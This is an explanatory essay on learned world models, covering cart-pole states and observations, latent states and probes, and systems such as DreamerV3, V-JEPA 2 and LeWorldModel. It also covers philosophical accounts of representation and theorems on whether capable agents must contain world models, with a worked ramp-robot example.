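# How closely learned world models track the physical world, and how they can be shaped to emphasise chosen aspects

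## World, data and learned model

A learned world model is a neural network that represents the state of some environment and usually predicts how that state will change. A robot arm can use one to test a movement before making it, and a game-playing program can practise inside one. A video generator may contain something like a world model even if nobody designed it to. Researchers ask how closely these models match the physical world behind their training data, and whether a designer can make them represent some features of that world and ignore others.

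In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism with a "small-scale model" of outside reality in its head could try out alternatives there and react more safely. As Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts, programmers of the late 1960s wrote such models by hand, most famously in SHRDLU, a program that answered questions about blocks on a table. The method did not work well in messier settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on internal models, declaring that "the world is its own best model". In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, could learn to predict an agent's surroundings and so help to train the agent. At about the same time, Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*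 (2026) places in the same lineage, combined a learned model with planning. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) brought the term back to prominence by describing an agent that was trained inside its own model of a video game and then moved to the actual game.

### A cart, a pole and a camera

In the cart-pole task, a cart on a straight track has a pole hinged to its top, and the goal is to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the manual page for a standard software version, describes the system with four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle and the pole's angular velocity. These make up the **environment state**, the true quantities that, together with the next push, determine what happens next under the laws of motion. A reference page titled *cart pole* also lists the masses, the length of the pole and the friction.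 These can be left out of the state while they are constant, but they belong in it if they differ between runs.

Gymnasium's software passes the four numbers directly to the program. A camera in front of the cart would instead provide an **observation**, which is what the sensors record. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels holds 12,288 numbers, most of which describe the wall behind the track. None of them is a velocity. Painting the cart red would change the observation without affecting the motion. Replacing the pole with a heavier one that looks identical would change the motion, but the observation would stay the same. According to World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), an essay from the company that Fei-Fei Li co-founded, the state is complete in principle, but no agent inside the world ever sees it directly.

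The network also contains a list of numbers, called the **latent state**, that stands for the environment state. The part of the network that computes it from observations is the **encoder**. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder turns each frame into 32 numbers, and the one in *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) produces 192. None of these numbers has a label, and the cart's position may be in one of them, spread across dozens, or missing.

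The field's terminology makes the three easy to confuse. Gymnasium's manual lists the four true quantities under "observation" because the program receives the state itself in that version of the task. Engineers also often call the latent state the "state".

### Why one frame is not enough

One frame shows the cart 0.10 m from the centre of the track, and the next shows it at 0.13 m. The frames are 0.02 s apart, which is the standard task's time step according to the constants in a copy of the task on docs.rs. The cart has moved 0.03 m in that time, so its speed is 1.5 m/s.

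Neither frame contains that figure. A cart rolling the other way at the same speed, from 0.16 m, would produce the same second frame. After another 0.02 seconds, one cart would be near 0.16 m and the other near 0.10 m. A network that receives only the second frame cannot distinguish the two cases, no matter how large it is or how long it trains. The same problem applies to the pole. If its angle changes from 2.0 to 2.6 degrees between frames, it is falling at 30 degrees per second, but a single frame showing 2.6 degrees is compatible with any rate.

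Two frames solve this in principle, but only roughly in practice. If each reading of the cart's position is off by up to 2 mm, the difference between two readings is off by up to 4 mm, and the velocity by up to 0.2 m/s. More frames help average out the error, so most designs keep some memory of the past, though in different places. Ha and Schmidhuber's encoder handles one frame at a time, and a separate recurrent network carries the history. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this kind of encoder memoryless. In DreamerV3, described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the encoder receives the recurrent memory along with the new frame. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) cuts video into small blocks that each span two frames, so even the smallest unit of input contains some motion.

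Ha and Schmidhuber tested how much memory helped a controller drive in a simulated car race. With only the single-frame code as input, the controller wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632 points over 100 random trials. Adding the recurrent network's memory raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. Memory improved the score, as the cart calculation suggests it should, but the 274-point gap does not isolate the effect of the missing velocity. The memory also carries a forecast of the next frame, and a slightly larger controller reached 788 on the single-frame code alone.

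### Predicting, and training to predict

The dynamics model, or predictor, is the part of the network that moves the latent state forward in time. It takes the current latent state and an action, here a push to the left or right, and predicts the next latent state. A **rollout** is a chain of these predictions in which each predicted state is fed back in with another action, with no new camera frame in between.

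Rollouts let an agent compare plans without carrying them out, but small errors can grow with each step. If the latent state puts the cart's velocity at 1.4 m/s when the truth is 1.5 m/s, the predicted position is wrong by 2 mm after one step. After fifty steps, or one second, it is wrong by 10 cm, even if the velocity error stays the same. Maes and colleagues limit this error by planning over a short horizon, carrying out only the first few actions, and then encoding a new frame and planning again.

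Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to minimise or maximise a quantity called the **training objective**. The **prediction target** is whatever the objective requires the network to predict. DreamerV3 has a decoder, which turns the latent state back into an image, and part of its objective measures the difference between that image and the real one. Training therefore pushes the latent state to keep the information needed to reproduce the whole image, including the wall.

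LeWorldModel has no decoder in its training objective. For each pair of consecutive frames the objective takes the squared distance between the latent state that the predictor expects and the latent state that the encoder computes from the frame when it arrives. By itself this objective has a useless solution: if the encoder turns every frame into the same 192 numbers, every prediction is perfect and the model contains nothing about the cart. Researchers call this collapse. Maes and colleagues prevent it with a second term, so that training minimises

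‖predicted next latent state − actual next latent state‖² + λ × (departure of the latent states from a bell-shaped spread)

with the weight λ normally at 0.1. To measure the departure they project a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and test, direction by direction, how far the values are from a normal distribution. A collapsed encoder puts every frame at a single point and does very badly on that test.

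### Reading a latent state

The 192 numbers in a latent state are unlabelled, so researchers use a **probe** to estimate the cart's position from them. A probe is a simple function, often just a weighted sum, that they fit after training the network and without changing it. For the filmed cart, they would collect frames for which the simulator supplies the cart's true position, compute each frame's latent state, fit the probe on some of the frames and check its estimates on the rest.

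The usual score is **R²**, the share of a quantity's variation that the estimates account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

If the cart's true positions in three frames are −0.2, 0 and 0.2 m, and the probe's estimates are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 m, the squared errors add up to 0.02. The squared distances of the true positions from their average add up to 0.08, so R² is 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. Perfect estimates score 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and worse estimates score below 0.

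Some papers instead report the correlation *r* between estimate and truth. On Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block towards a target, Maes and colleagues fitted weighted-sum probes to LeWorldModel and reached correlations of 0.986 for the block's location and 0.902 for its angle. Squaring 0.902 gives about 0.81, the R² that the angle probe would have if its estimates were corrected for any constant offset or scale error. Using a small neural network as the probe raised the correlation for the angle to 0.990, so the latent state did contain the angle, but a weighted sum could not fully extract it. A high probe score is evidence that the latent state contains the information, but it does not establish that the predictor uses it. A more powerful probe may also be computing more of the property itself, rather than reading it from the latent state.

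A latent state can also omit information without harming the predictions that don't depend on it. In the frictionless version of the task, the pole's acceleration depends on its angle, its angular velocity and the push, but not on the cart's position. A model without the cart's position could therefore predict the pole's fall exactly, but it couldn't predict when the cart would reach the end of the track. Such a model is an **abstraction**: it deliberately omits part of the environment state and can still be right about the part it keeps. A **faithful model** keeps the whole environment state, and its predictions match what the environment does. A model that omits the angular velocity by accident is neither an abstraction nor a faithful model.

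### Four kinds of system

*Latent dynamics models* are built to control an agent. They come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) described an early example, PlaNet, which learns from images and plans in latent space. DreamerV3 uses short rollouts of latent states to train two networks, one that chooses actions and one that judges them. With a single configuration, the method worked on more than 150 tasks, including collecting diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*. TD-MPC2 has no decoder. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and does not necessarily lead to good control, so their model predicts the next latent state, the reward and the expected total of later rewards.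 Such a model need not represent the pattern on the wall behind the cart. At each step, the system tries many action sequences in rollouts, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (*JEPA*) is a network that learns by predicting the latent state of future or hidden observations instead of their pixels. TD-MPC2 also makes such predictions, but V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, unlike TD-MPC2, learn without any reward. To train V-JEPA 2, Assran and colleagues at Meta hid patches in over a million hours of video and had the network predict the latent representation of the hidden parts. They reason that a pixel-based objective penalises errors in both the path of a moving object, which is predictable, and the exact position of every blade of grass, which is not. This stage involves no actions. The team then froze the encoder and trained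 a new predictor, which takes actions as input, on less than 62 hours of robot video. Using this predictor, robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects, although the team had collected no training data in either laboratory. LeWorldModel is far smaller, with 15 million parameters, and takes actions into account from the start.

A *video generator* produces footage. OpenAI's Sora turns a text prompt into a clip, and Google's Genie 3 generates frames in real time in response to a user's controls. World Labs classes such systems as renderers, which show what a viewer would see rather than what is there. For example, buildings that look flawless from a drone can lose their consistent shape when a user tries to drive between them. A generator that produces realistic footage of the cart may well track the cart's speed internally, since the next frames depend on it, but a realistic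 clip doesn't guarantee that it does.

The remaining kind is the *sequence model*, a network that learns to continue strings of symbols such as words, game moves or street directions. Its designers don't build a world model into it, and researchers disagree about whether one forms anyway. Quanta Magazine reports that prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, took it as obvious that large language models contain one. The magazine concluded in September 2025 that they appear to learn many disconnected rules of thumb. Its main example is a model from Harvard and MIT that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan, until the researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random and its performance collapsed. A model with a consistent street map could easily have found detours. The result is good evidence about this model of Manhattan, but it doesn't settle whether other sequence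 models contain a world model.

### A term without an agreed meaning

Researchers do not agree on which of these systems count as world models. *WorldFoundry* (2026) calls the lack of a precise shared definition a fundamental obstacle because it encourages people to conflate different modelling goals. Much of the disagreement is about the roles of actions and pixels. The survey *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) contrasts NVIDIA's definition, in which a world model learns an environment's dynamics and generates video, with that of Danijar Hafner's group, which treats predicting latent states from actions as the core. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes predicting the next scene of a video the central task. An international team's proposal, reported in The Decoder's *Researchers define what counts as a world model*, requires perception, interaction and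 memory, and therefore excludes text-to-video systems such as Sora.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes a further disagreement about what world models are for. Some researchers think their purpose is to understand the present situation, and that prediction is mainly a way to train them. Others judge a model by the futures it generates. The paper favours the first view.

In practice, people don't consistently follow either rule when they apply the label. The survey *World Models* (2026) observes that a video generator may be called a world model just because its footage is realistic, even if it has no notion of action, while a lightweight latent model that plans well may seem too narrow to qualify. By that usage, a system that can generate video of the cart and pole would be more likely to get the label than one that can keep the pole balanced.

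## What it means for training to tie a model to its environment

A network can produce video that looks right, or keep a pole balanced, without containing a world model. A program could predict every next board in noughts and crosses from a lookup table of move sequences, but it would be odd to call that table a model of the game. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this example in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* to explain why they define a world model by what is inside the network, not by how well it performs.

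### Two routes to the same floor plan

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is an actual living room with the robot in it. A camera applies the observation function, α, which turns the room into an image, the data X. The early layers of the network, f₁, compute an internal state, Z, from the image, and the later layers, f₂, turn Z into motor commands, the output Y.

Now take a floor plan of the room with a mark where the robot stands. The plan, M, omits almost everything, including the colour of the sofa and the dust. A person with a tape measure could get from the real room to the marked plan, and φ stands for that procedure. The network contains the world model M if some simple function g, such as a weighted sum, produces the same marked plan from the internal state alone:

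φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for every state w of the world

The left-hand side maps the room directly to a mark on the plan, and the right-hand side must reach the same mark through the camera and then the network.

Both φ and g need to be simple, because otherwise every network would pass. Someone could pick any function of Z, call its output M, and define φ as whatever makes the equation true. A very complicated g may also compute M itself instead of reading out something the network has already computed. Researchers usually limit g to a weighted sum or a very small network, which makes it the probe they were already using. Li and colleagues mostly limit φ to procedures that a person can describe in ordinary terms, and they concede that this is vague. They also expect the equation to hold only approximately. A network may combine a partial world model with rules of thumb, as appears to be the case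 for Othello-GPT, which learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello.

The definition concerns only states. It doesn't require the network to predict anything, and it leaves the effects of actions for later work. This differs from ordinary usage, so the network that Ha and Schmidhuber called a world model need not contain one in this sense.

### Information that training did not add

A probe can find the cart's position in the latent state simply because the position was already easy to read from the camera image. Suppose the cart is red, the wall behind it is plain grey and nothing else in view is red. If we multiply each pixel's redness by its column number and add up the results, the total rises in step with the cart's position. This total is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so the same kind of probe could have found the position in the raw image. If the network receives two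 frames at once, the difference between their totals also gives the velocity.

For this reason, Li and colleagues call a world model *learned* only if no equally simple function recovers M directly from the data. A network that passes the cart's position along unchanged fails this condition because its computation has added nothing, even though the position could still be useful to a planner.

The same problem is harder to spot in text. Counting how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large body of writing gives each word a row of counts, without a neural network. Towns in the same region tend to have similar rows, because writers mention them alongside the same rivers and neighbouring towns. Even after the table is compressed to the few directions in which its rows differ most, weighted sums of what remains recover a good deal, including which capital belongs to which country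 and some rough geography. In the 2014 report on GloVe, a method for turning words into lists of numbers, a plain compression of the counts came remarkably close to the finished method. The compression matters because the full table has so many columns that some weighted sum of them would almost certainly fit any modest target, meaningful or not.

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that probes that take weighted sums of a language model's internal states could read the locations of places and the dates of events from models such as Llama 2. Li and colleagues want more work before this is called a learned world model. A prompt that names one town does not contain counts of how often words appear together in the training text, so the model must have stored something during training. But it may have stored only those counts, which could themselves carry the geographic information. Fitting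 the same probes to a compressed version of the counts, and comparing the errors, would show how much the network had added.

Measurements taken over time can contain even more. Floris Takens proved that if a system's state consists of n numbers and evolves smoothly by itself, then under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity form a smoothly distorted copy of the whole state. An undisturbed cart and pole has four such numbers, so nine readings could be enough. (Readings of the pole's angle won't work in the frictionless version, because the angle doesn't depend on where the cart is.) Finding the full state in a network trained on such readings would not show that the network had learned it, because the nine readings side by side would already contain it. One check is to fit the probe to a network with random, untrained weights. If the probe does as well there, its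 success isn't due to training.

Sometimes what a network represents is unsurprising given its training task. For example, a network trained to label reviews as happy or angry will represent the reviewer's mood. Li and colleagues call a world model *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from the network's output.

An internal state can also contain a model that the rest of the network never uses. Suppose the floor plan can be read from one half of Z, but the later layers compute the motor commands from the other half. Probes would find the plan even though it has no effect on the commands. To learn whether a network uses a model, researchers have to alter the internal state and watch the output. Alec Radford and colleagues did this in 2017 with a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When they held that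 neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. This makes the neuron a *causal* world model of the reviewer's sentiment, though an incomplete one, since sentiment alone doesn't determine the next character. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will find a complete causal world model inside ChatGPT. They suspect that general-purpose systems contain at most local models, which apply to some subjects and not others.

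### Faithful models and sound abstractions

A floor plan is enough for that definition. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, require much more of what they call a faithful model. Write f(s, a) for the state that really follows state s and action a, f̂ for the network's predictor, and r(s) for the latent state that results when the sensors record s and the encoder processes the recording. The model is faithful if

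f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every s and a

r(s) ≠ r(s′) whenever s ≠ s′

The equation means that encoding a state and then predicting the next step gives the same latent state as taking the true step and then encoding the result. The inequality means that no two environment states can share a latent state. A single-frame encoder violates the inequality for the filmed cart, because one frame doesn't show the cart's velocity.

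LeWorldModel's main training term measures violations of the equation and needs no access to the true state. The term does not penalise merging states, so a collapsed encoder, which maps every input to the same representation, satisfies the equation perfectly.

A model can also keep the whole state and still predict badly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a cart-pole planner the true state as its latent state and added noise to otherwise exact predictions. Probes still recovered the state with an R² of 1, but the planner's reward fell. They therefore use probes to test the state and a separate score, latent rollout consistency, to test the predictions.

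A model that satisfies the equation but not the inequality is an abstraction whose predictions are right about the part it keeps. For example, a pointer on a dial might make a quarter turn clockwise every second, so that it points up, right, down and left in turn. A model with only two latent states has to merge these four positions, and whether it works depends on which ones it merges.

| What the pointer does | Up and down share V; left and right share H | Up and right share P; down and left share Q |
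|---|---|---|
| up → right | V → H | P → P |
| right → down | H → V | P → Q |
| down → left | V → H | Q → Q |
| left → up | H → V | Q → P |

In the middle column, V always leads to H and H to V. The model can't tell up from down, but it always predicts correctly whether the pointer will be vertical or horizontal. In the right-hand column, P sometimes leads to P and sometimes to Q. A predictor that receives only P can be right only half the time, however much it is trained. Remembering the previous latent state would help, because P after Q always means that the pointer is up, but the model would then be separating the states it had merged.

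An abstraction is sound only for a particular set of actions. If the motor gains a second setting that turns the pointer only when it is pointing up, then up leads to right while down stays down. V no longer has a single successor, so the good model becomes a bad one. Rewards also limit which states can be merged. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compare their definition with homomorphisms of decision processes, which allow merging but must preserve rewards as well as transitions. If an agent earns a point whenever the pointer is up, a model that merges up with down is useless to the agent, however well it predicts.

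We can check all this by hand for a dial, but nobody can list the environment state of a kitchen or a road, so faithfulness there is an ideal that we can't confirm by testing. The practical question is whether the states that a model merges behave alike under the actions the agent will take.

### Matching is cheap

The dial model flips between V and H once a second, and the seconds count on a clock in the next room flips between odd and even at the same rate. Both formal definitions apply only once somebody has chosen the pointer as the thing to compare the network with. What makes the latent state about the pointer rather than the clock, or about anything, is a philosophical question.

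A popular answer, structural correspondence, is that internal states represent places or colours when the relations among the states mirror those among the places or colours. In a rat's hippocampus, the cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to fire together, and in several models of route planning, the rat runs this network offline to find a short path. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that prompts naming similar colours produce similar internal activity in language models, and that the pattern matches a standard colour space modestly but significantly.

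This idea is attractive because a system doesn't need eyes to have such a structure. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable and learns to continue English conversations without ever encountering a coconut. Their intuition is that the octopus doesn't refer to coconuts when it uses the word "coconut", but perhaps it does if structure can carry meaning.

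However, philosophers have objected since the 1920s that almost any set of states mirrors almost anything, given enough freedom in pairing things up. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that a language model's measure of distance is fixed in advance, so a match with the world is not automatic. This is a fair answer to that objection, but it doesn't help to decide which of two similar targets a model represents. Williams (2025) raises this problem in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*. The way people use colour words mirrors the colours themselves, so a network might match the colours while tracking only the words.

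Williams therefore requires the network to exploit the correspondence, which means that its processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states and its success must depend on how well those relations match the thing in question. There is some evidence of this sensitivity. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found in 2024 that language models name a country's capital partly by adding a particular vector to their internal state. Adding the vector from a question about Poland while the model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

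To judge whether a network succeeds, one first has to say what its task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard. The answer "Warsaw" would be wrong if the task were to name the capital, but still correct if the task were to continue text as people write it. Williams uses the network's training history to determine its task. Pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text, rewards probable continuations whether or not they are true. Fine-tuning on human ratings rewards answers partly because the raters judge them honest and helpful, so truth can become part of the task. A network that has only been pretrained might still compute the real capital as a step in predicting a probable word.

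Researchers could test the two possibilities by distorting a network's internal geometry towards true pairs, such as Australia and Canberra, or towards pairs that merely occur together often, such as Australia and Sydney, and seeing which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues came close to this test in 2023, when they pushed the internal states of two language models away from the true coordinates of cities and found that the models got worse at naming the country. But the experiment had no comparison with word statistics, and Williams objects to grading those models on geography because they had been trained only to predict text. The problem is much smaller for a network that steers a real cart, because its camera points at the cart and the network fails when the cart runs off the track.

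### Meaning from selection

The idea that history settles what a system is supposed to do comes from teleosemantics, the view that a state means whatever selection shaped it to reflect. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* traces this view to work by the philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau in the mid-1980s. The book chapter *Teleosemantics* explains Millikan's analysis using monkeys that run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The monkey that gives a call is its producer, and the monkeys that respond are its consumers, whose behaviour fixes what the call means. The first call means "leopard" because running up a tree keeps a monkey alive when a leopard is near.

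The same reasoning applies to any kind of optimisation, including training a network. A symbol means whatever the process that shaped it was adjusting it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a city and the city is not about the map, although each carries information about the other. The mapmaker adjusted the map to match the city. The view also allows for mistakes. An alarm call that natural selection shaped to reflect the presence of leopards still means "leopard" when a large dog sets it off, so in that case it is false. If the call meant whatever set it off, it would mean "leopard or dog" and could never be false.

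Teleosemantics is less good at determining exactly what a state means. In *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, Pesonen (2026) complains that it still struggles with simple cases after decades of work. For example, frogs snap at small dark things that fly past because those things have usually been flies, and also because they have usually been food, and history doesn't obviously favour one description. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have a more basic objection, that a simple mind can target a thing without representing it as being any particular way. Mann and Pain discuss this objection in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (2021).

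In Søgaard's thought experiment, a pretrained language model is so good that fine-tuning leaves all its parameters unchanged. If only fine-tuning can confer reference to the world, then one of two identical files refers to the world and the other doesn't. People then copy both files, and copy the copies. Søgaard finds this absurd. A defender can answer that history matters elsewhere too, since a perfect forgery of a banknote is still not money. But identical networks make identical predictions, so a meaning that depends on history can't affect how accurate a model is, only what counts as an error.

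*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to argue against people who have used it to claim that language models represent the world. It argues that because pretraining selects for predicting text, a pretrained model's internal states represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of outputs. It adds that a system may not need to represent the world to understand things about it.

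An earlier paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), takes the opposite view, arguing that at least some language models do meet the conditions for referring to the world. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), its reasoning is that fine-tuning requires a model to bring its outputs into line with how things are, and that examples within a prompt may do the same. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* also points out that people often have contact with the things they talk about only through other people's words. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) draws on several theories of representation to argue that the internal activity of language models is about the world. Its argument relies partly on probing, so it is subject to the co-occurrence problem.

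Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, sides with the sceptics, arguing that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, whereas a system selected for adequate language is connected to the world only through the people who rate it. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, also denies that language models represent the world directly. He thinks they represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have constructed.

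How closely training ties a model to its environment depends largely on whether raters check the facts. A rater who marks from memory would go on rewarding "Warsaw" after Poland's capital moved to Kraków, as the ICML paper's argument implies, but one who looked up the capital first would reward the correct answer. Some training signals don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs or crashes, or whether a robot's gripper holds or drops a cup. The argument about human beliefs hardly applies to these signals, or to prediction targets that come from a camera.

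### Judging a model by its job

Another approach is to ask whether a model does its job, setting aside what it is really about. Wendy Parker takes this approach to scientific models in *Model Evaluation* (2020). A model is adequate for a purpose in a given kind of use if people who use it that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example is a storm surge simulation used to predict whether the sea near a hurricane will rise past a dangerous level within 48 hours. Its adequacy is judged for particular forecasters following a particular method in ordinary conditions, including a climate like today's, and the same model could be inadequate in a different climate.

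This approach makes sense of deliberate omissions, which would count as flaws if accuracy were the only standard. A modeller may leave out a process she knows to be real to find out how much it contributes. The approach also makes sense of abstractions, such as the pole model without the cart's position, which is adequate for one job but not for another.

Pesonen extends the approach from scientific models to minds. A brain can't get its representations by declaration, the way a diner can declare that a pepper mill stands for Kaunas, because declaring something already requires representations. Pesonen answers that learning supplies the purpose. An animal pursues its goals, notices when its predictions fail, and switches to a model that predicts better. But it only compares its predictions with observations, never its model with reality, and the same is true of a network in training. A model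 can therefore be adequate for bad reasons and stay adequate until circumstances change. Parker's account allows for this by letting people include the reasons in the purpose, so that the model must predict correctly because it accounts for the main causes.

In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that adequacy for purpose may be a poor standard for evaluating data when different people generate and use them. Pretrained world models raise a similar problem if their makers can't know how others will use them.

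Brooks would have left the model out. The cart and pole show the appeal of this approach. A controller can read the pole's angle and angular velocity fifty times a second and push the cart towards the side on which the pole is falling. This keeps the pole up until the cart runs out of track. The controller uses no rollouts, so no errors build up, and its sensor readings are never out of date in the way that a stored model can be.

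If the goal changes to parking the cart at the left-hand end, the same controller has learned nothing it can use. Pesonen explains that an agent that has only learned which action is rewarded in each situation must learn again by trial and error, and may overwrite the old skill while doing so. An agent with a model can first try out the new goal in a rollout.

A system built without an explicit world model may still learn one. Li and colleagues mention navigation agents that seem to have developed internal maps even though their designers gave them no model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider contrast Brooks with recent work by Richens and colleagues, who have tried to show mathematically that any sufficiently general goal-directed agent must learn a world model.

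## What theorems prove about the need for a world model

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby argued that good control requires a model, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that acts to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Their theorem proves much less than the title suggests, so Brooks's controllers, which work without models, don't necessarily contradict it.

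### The good regulator theorem

According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby proved that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must always respond to the same system state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpret this rule as a model of the system, in which each action represents the state that prompts it.

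However, the rule may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a valve separates a water tank from the mains, whose pressure varies. A regulator that always keeps the valve shut holds the water level perfectly steady, so it counts as a model of the mains even though it contains no information about the pressure.

The premises also rarely hold, because few real controllers are exactly optimal and few aim only at predictability. A tank that is always empty is as predictable as one that is always full. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) adds that a constant response can be enough for immediate control but fails when an agent must coordinate many steps. More recent theorems therefore start from harder tasks.

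### Agents that cope with changed environments

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered agents that must keep performing well when somebody changes their environment, which is called an intervention. They proved that if an agent has low regret across a large enough set of interventions, meaning it falls only slightly short of the best possible agent, it must have learned an approximate causal model, which represents what influences what.

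For example, pressing a button might start a pump and light a lamp in the same time step. The pump might power the lamp, or a light sensor next to the lamp might start the pump. An agent that only presses the button can plan perfectly without knowing which is true. If someone removes the bulb, the pump still starts in the first case but not in the second, so an agent that must also do well after that change has to know which device controls the other.

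This proof also gives a procedure for extracting the causal model from the agent's choices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the procedure needs unlimited, exact answers from the agent, and lists recovering the model from a limited sample of behaviour as an open problem for mathematicians.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem concerns an agent given different goals in one fixed environment. The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and this dependence doesn't change over time. The agent sees the true state at every step. A world model here is a table of estimates P̂ of the true probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

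Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. The agent must achieve each sub-goal immediately, in the next step or eventually. For example, "Get to the kitchen eventually, then switch on the dishwasher in the next step" has two sub-goals, so its depth is 2. A goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer.

The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at all goals up to some depth n. Its chance of achieving each one must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must succeed at least 40% of the time. The agent must also be deterministic, which means that it always responds in the same way to the same history and goal. Its choices then fix an estimate of every transition probability, with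 an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The error bound shrinks as the goals get deeper and grows with the failure rate. The proof requires no assumptions about the agent's design or training.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state, but not how likely that is. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent performs perfectly on these one-step goals, its choices cannot be used to bound any transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so no set of choices can rule out any value.

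### Recovering a probability of 0.7

Suppose a delivery robot that drives forward from the foot of a ramp reaches the top with probability 0.7 and otherwise slides back. An observer who doesn't know this probability offers the robot a choice of two tasks. In both, the robot attempts the ramp ten times, returning to the foot after each attempt. In the first task, it must start by driving forward, and at most k attempts may reach the top. In the second, it must start by waiting, and more than k attempts must reach the top. The robot starts elsewhere in the building, so its first action isn't one of the ten attempts.

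The robot can't influence whether an attempt succeeds, so its only real decision is which task to take on. Its opening action reveals that decision, and the observer doesn't have to watch the attempts. The chance of exactly r successes is

10! / (r!(10 − r)!) × 0.7ʳ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ʳ

Adding these chances up gives the best possible probability of completing each task.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better opening action |
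|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | wait |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | wait |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | drive |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | drive |

As the observer raises k from zero, a perfect robot switches from waiting to driving at k = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.70. This matches the true probability exactly only by luck, because any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch. Richens and colleagues' published algorithm subtracts 0.5 from 7 before dividing, so it returns 0.65.

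A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the opening action and two for each attempt. The theorem guarantees an error of at most √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 20), or about 0.145. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the observer would need a robot competent at goals with 2,100 attempts, or a depth of 4,201.

An imperfect robot may switch at the wrong value of k, but its failure rate limits the error. With a failure rate of 0.5, it can choose the worse task only if that task's chance of success is at least half the other's. This is true at k = 6 and k = 7 but not at 5 or 8, so the robot must switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. Even with a failure rate of 0.9, the robot must switch between 5 and 9.

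The example also shows why competence requires accuracy. A robot with an estimate of 0.5 would switch at k = 5. It would then choose a task with a 15% chance of success over one with an 85% chance, which is a failure rate of 82% on that choice. If we assume only that the robot acts consistently with its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate.

The estimate can miss rare events altogether. If the chance of reaching the top were 1%, a perfect robot would bet on no successes in ten attempts, so the estimate would be zero. Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons need not learn unlikely transitions, which matters if one of those transitions is an accident.

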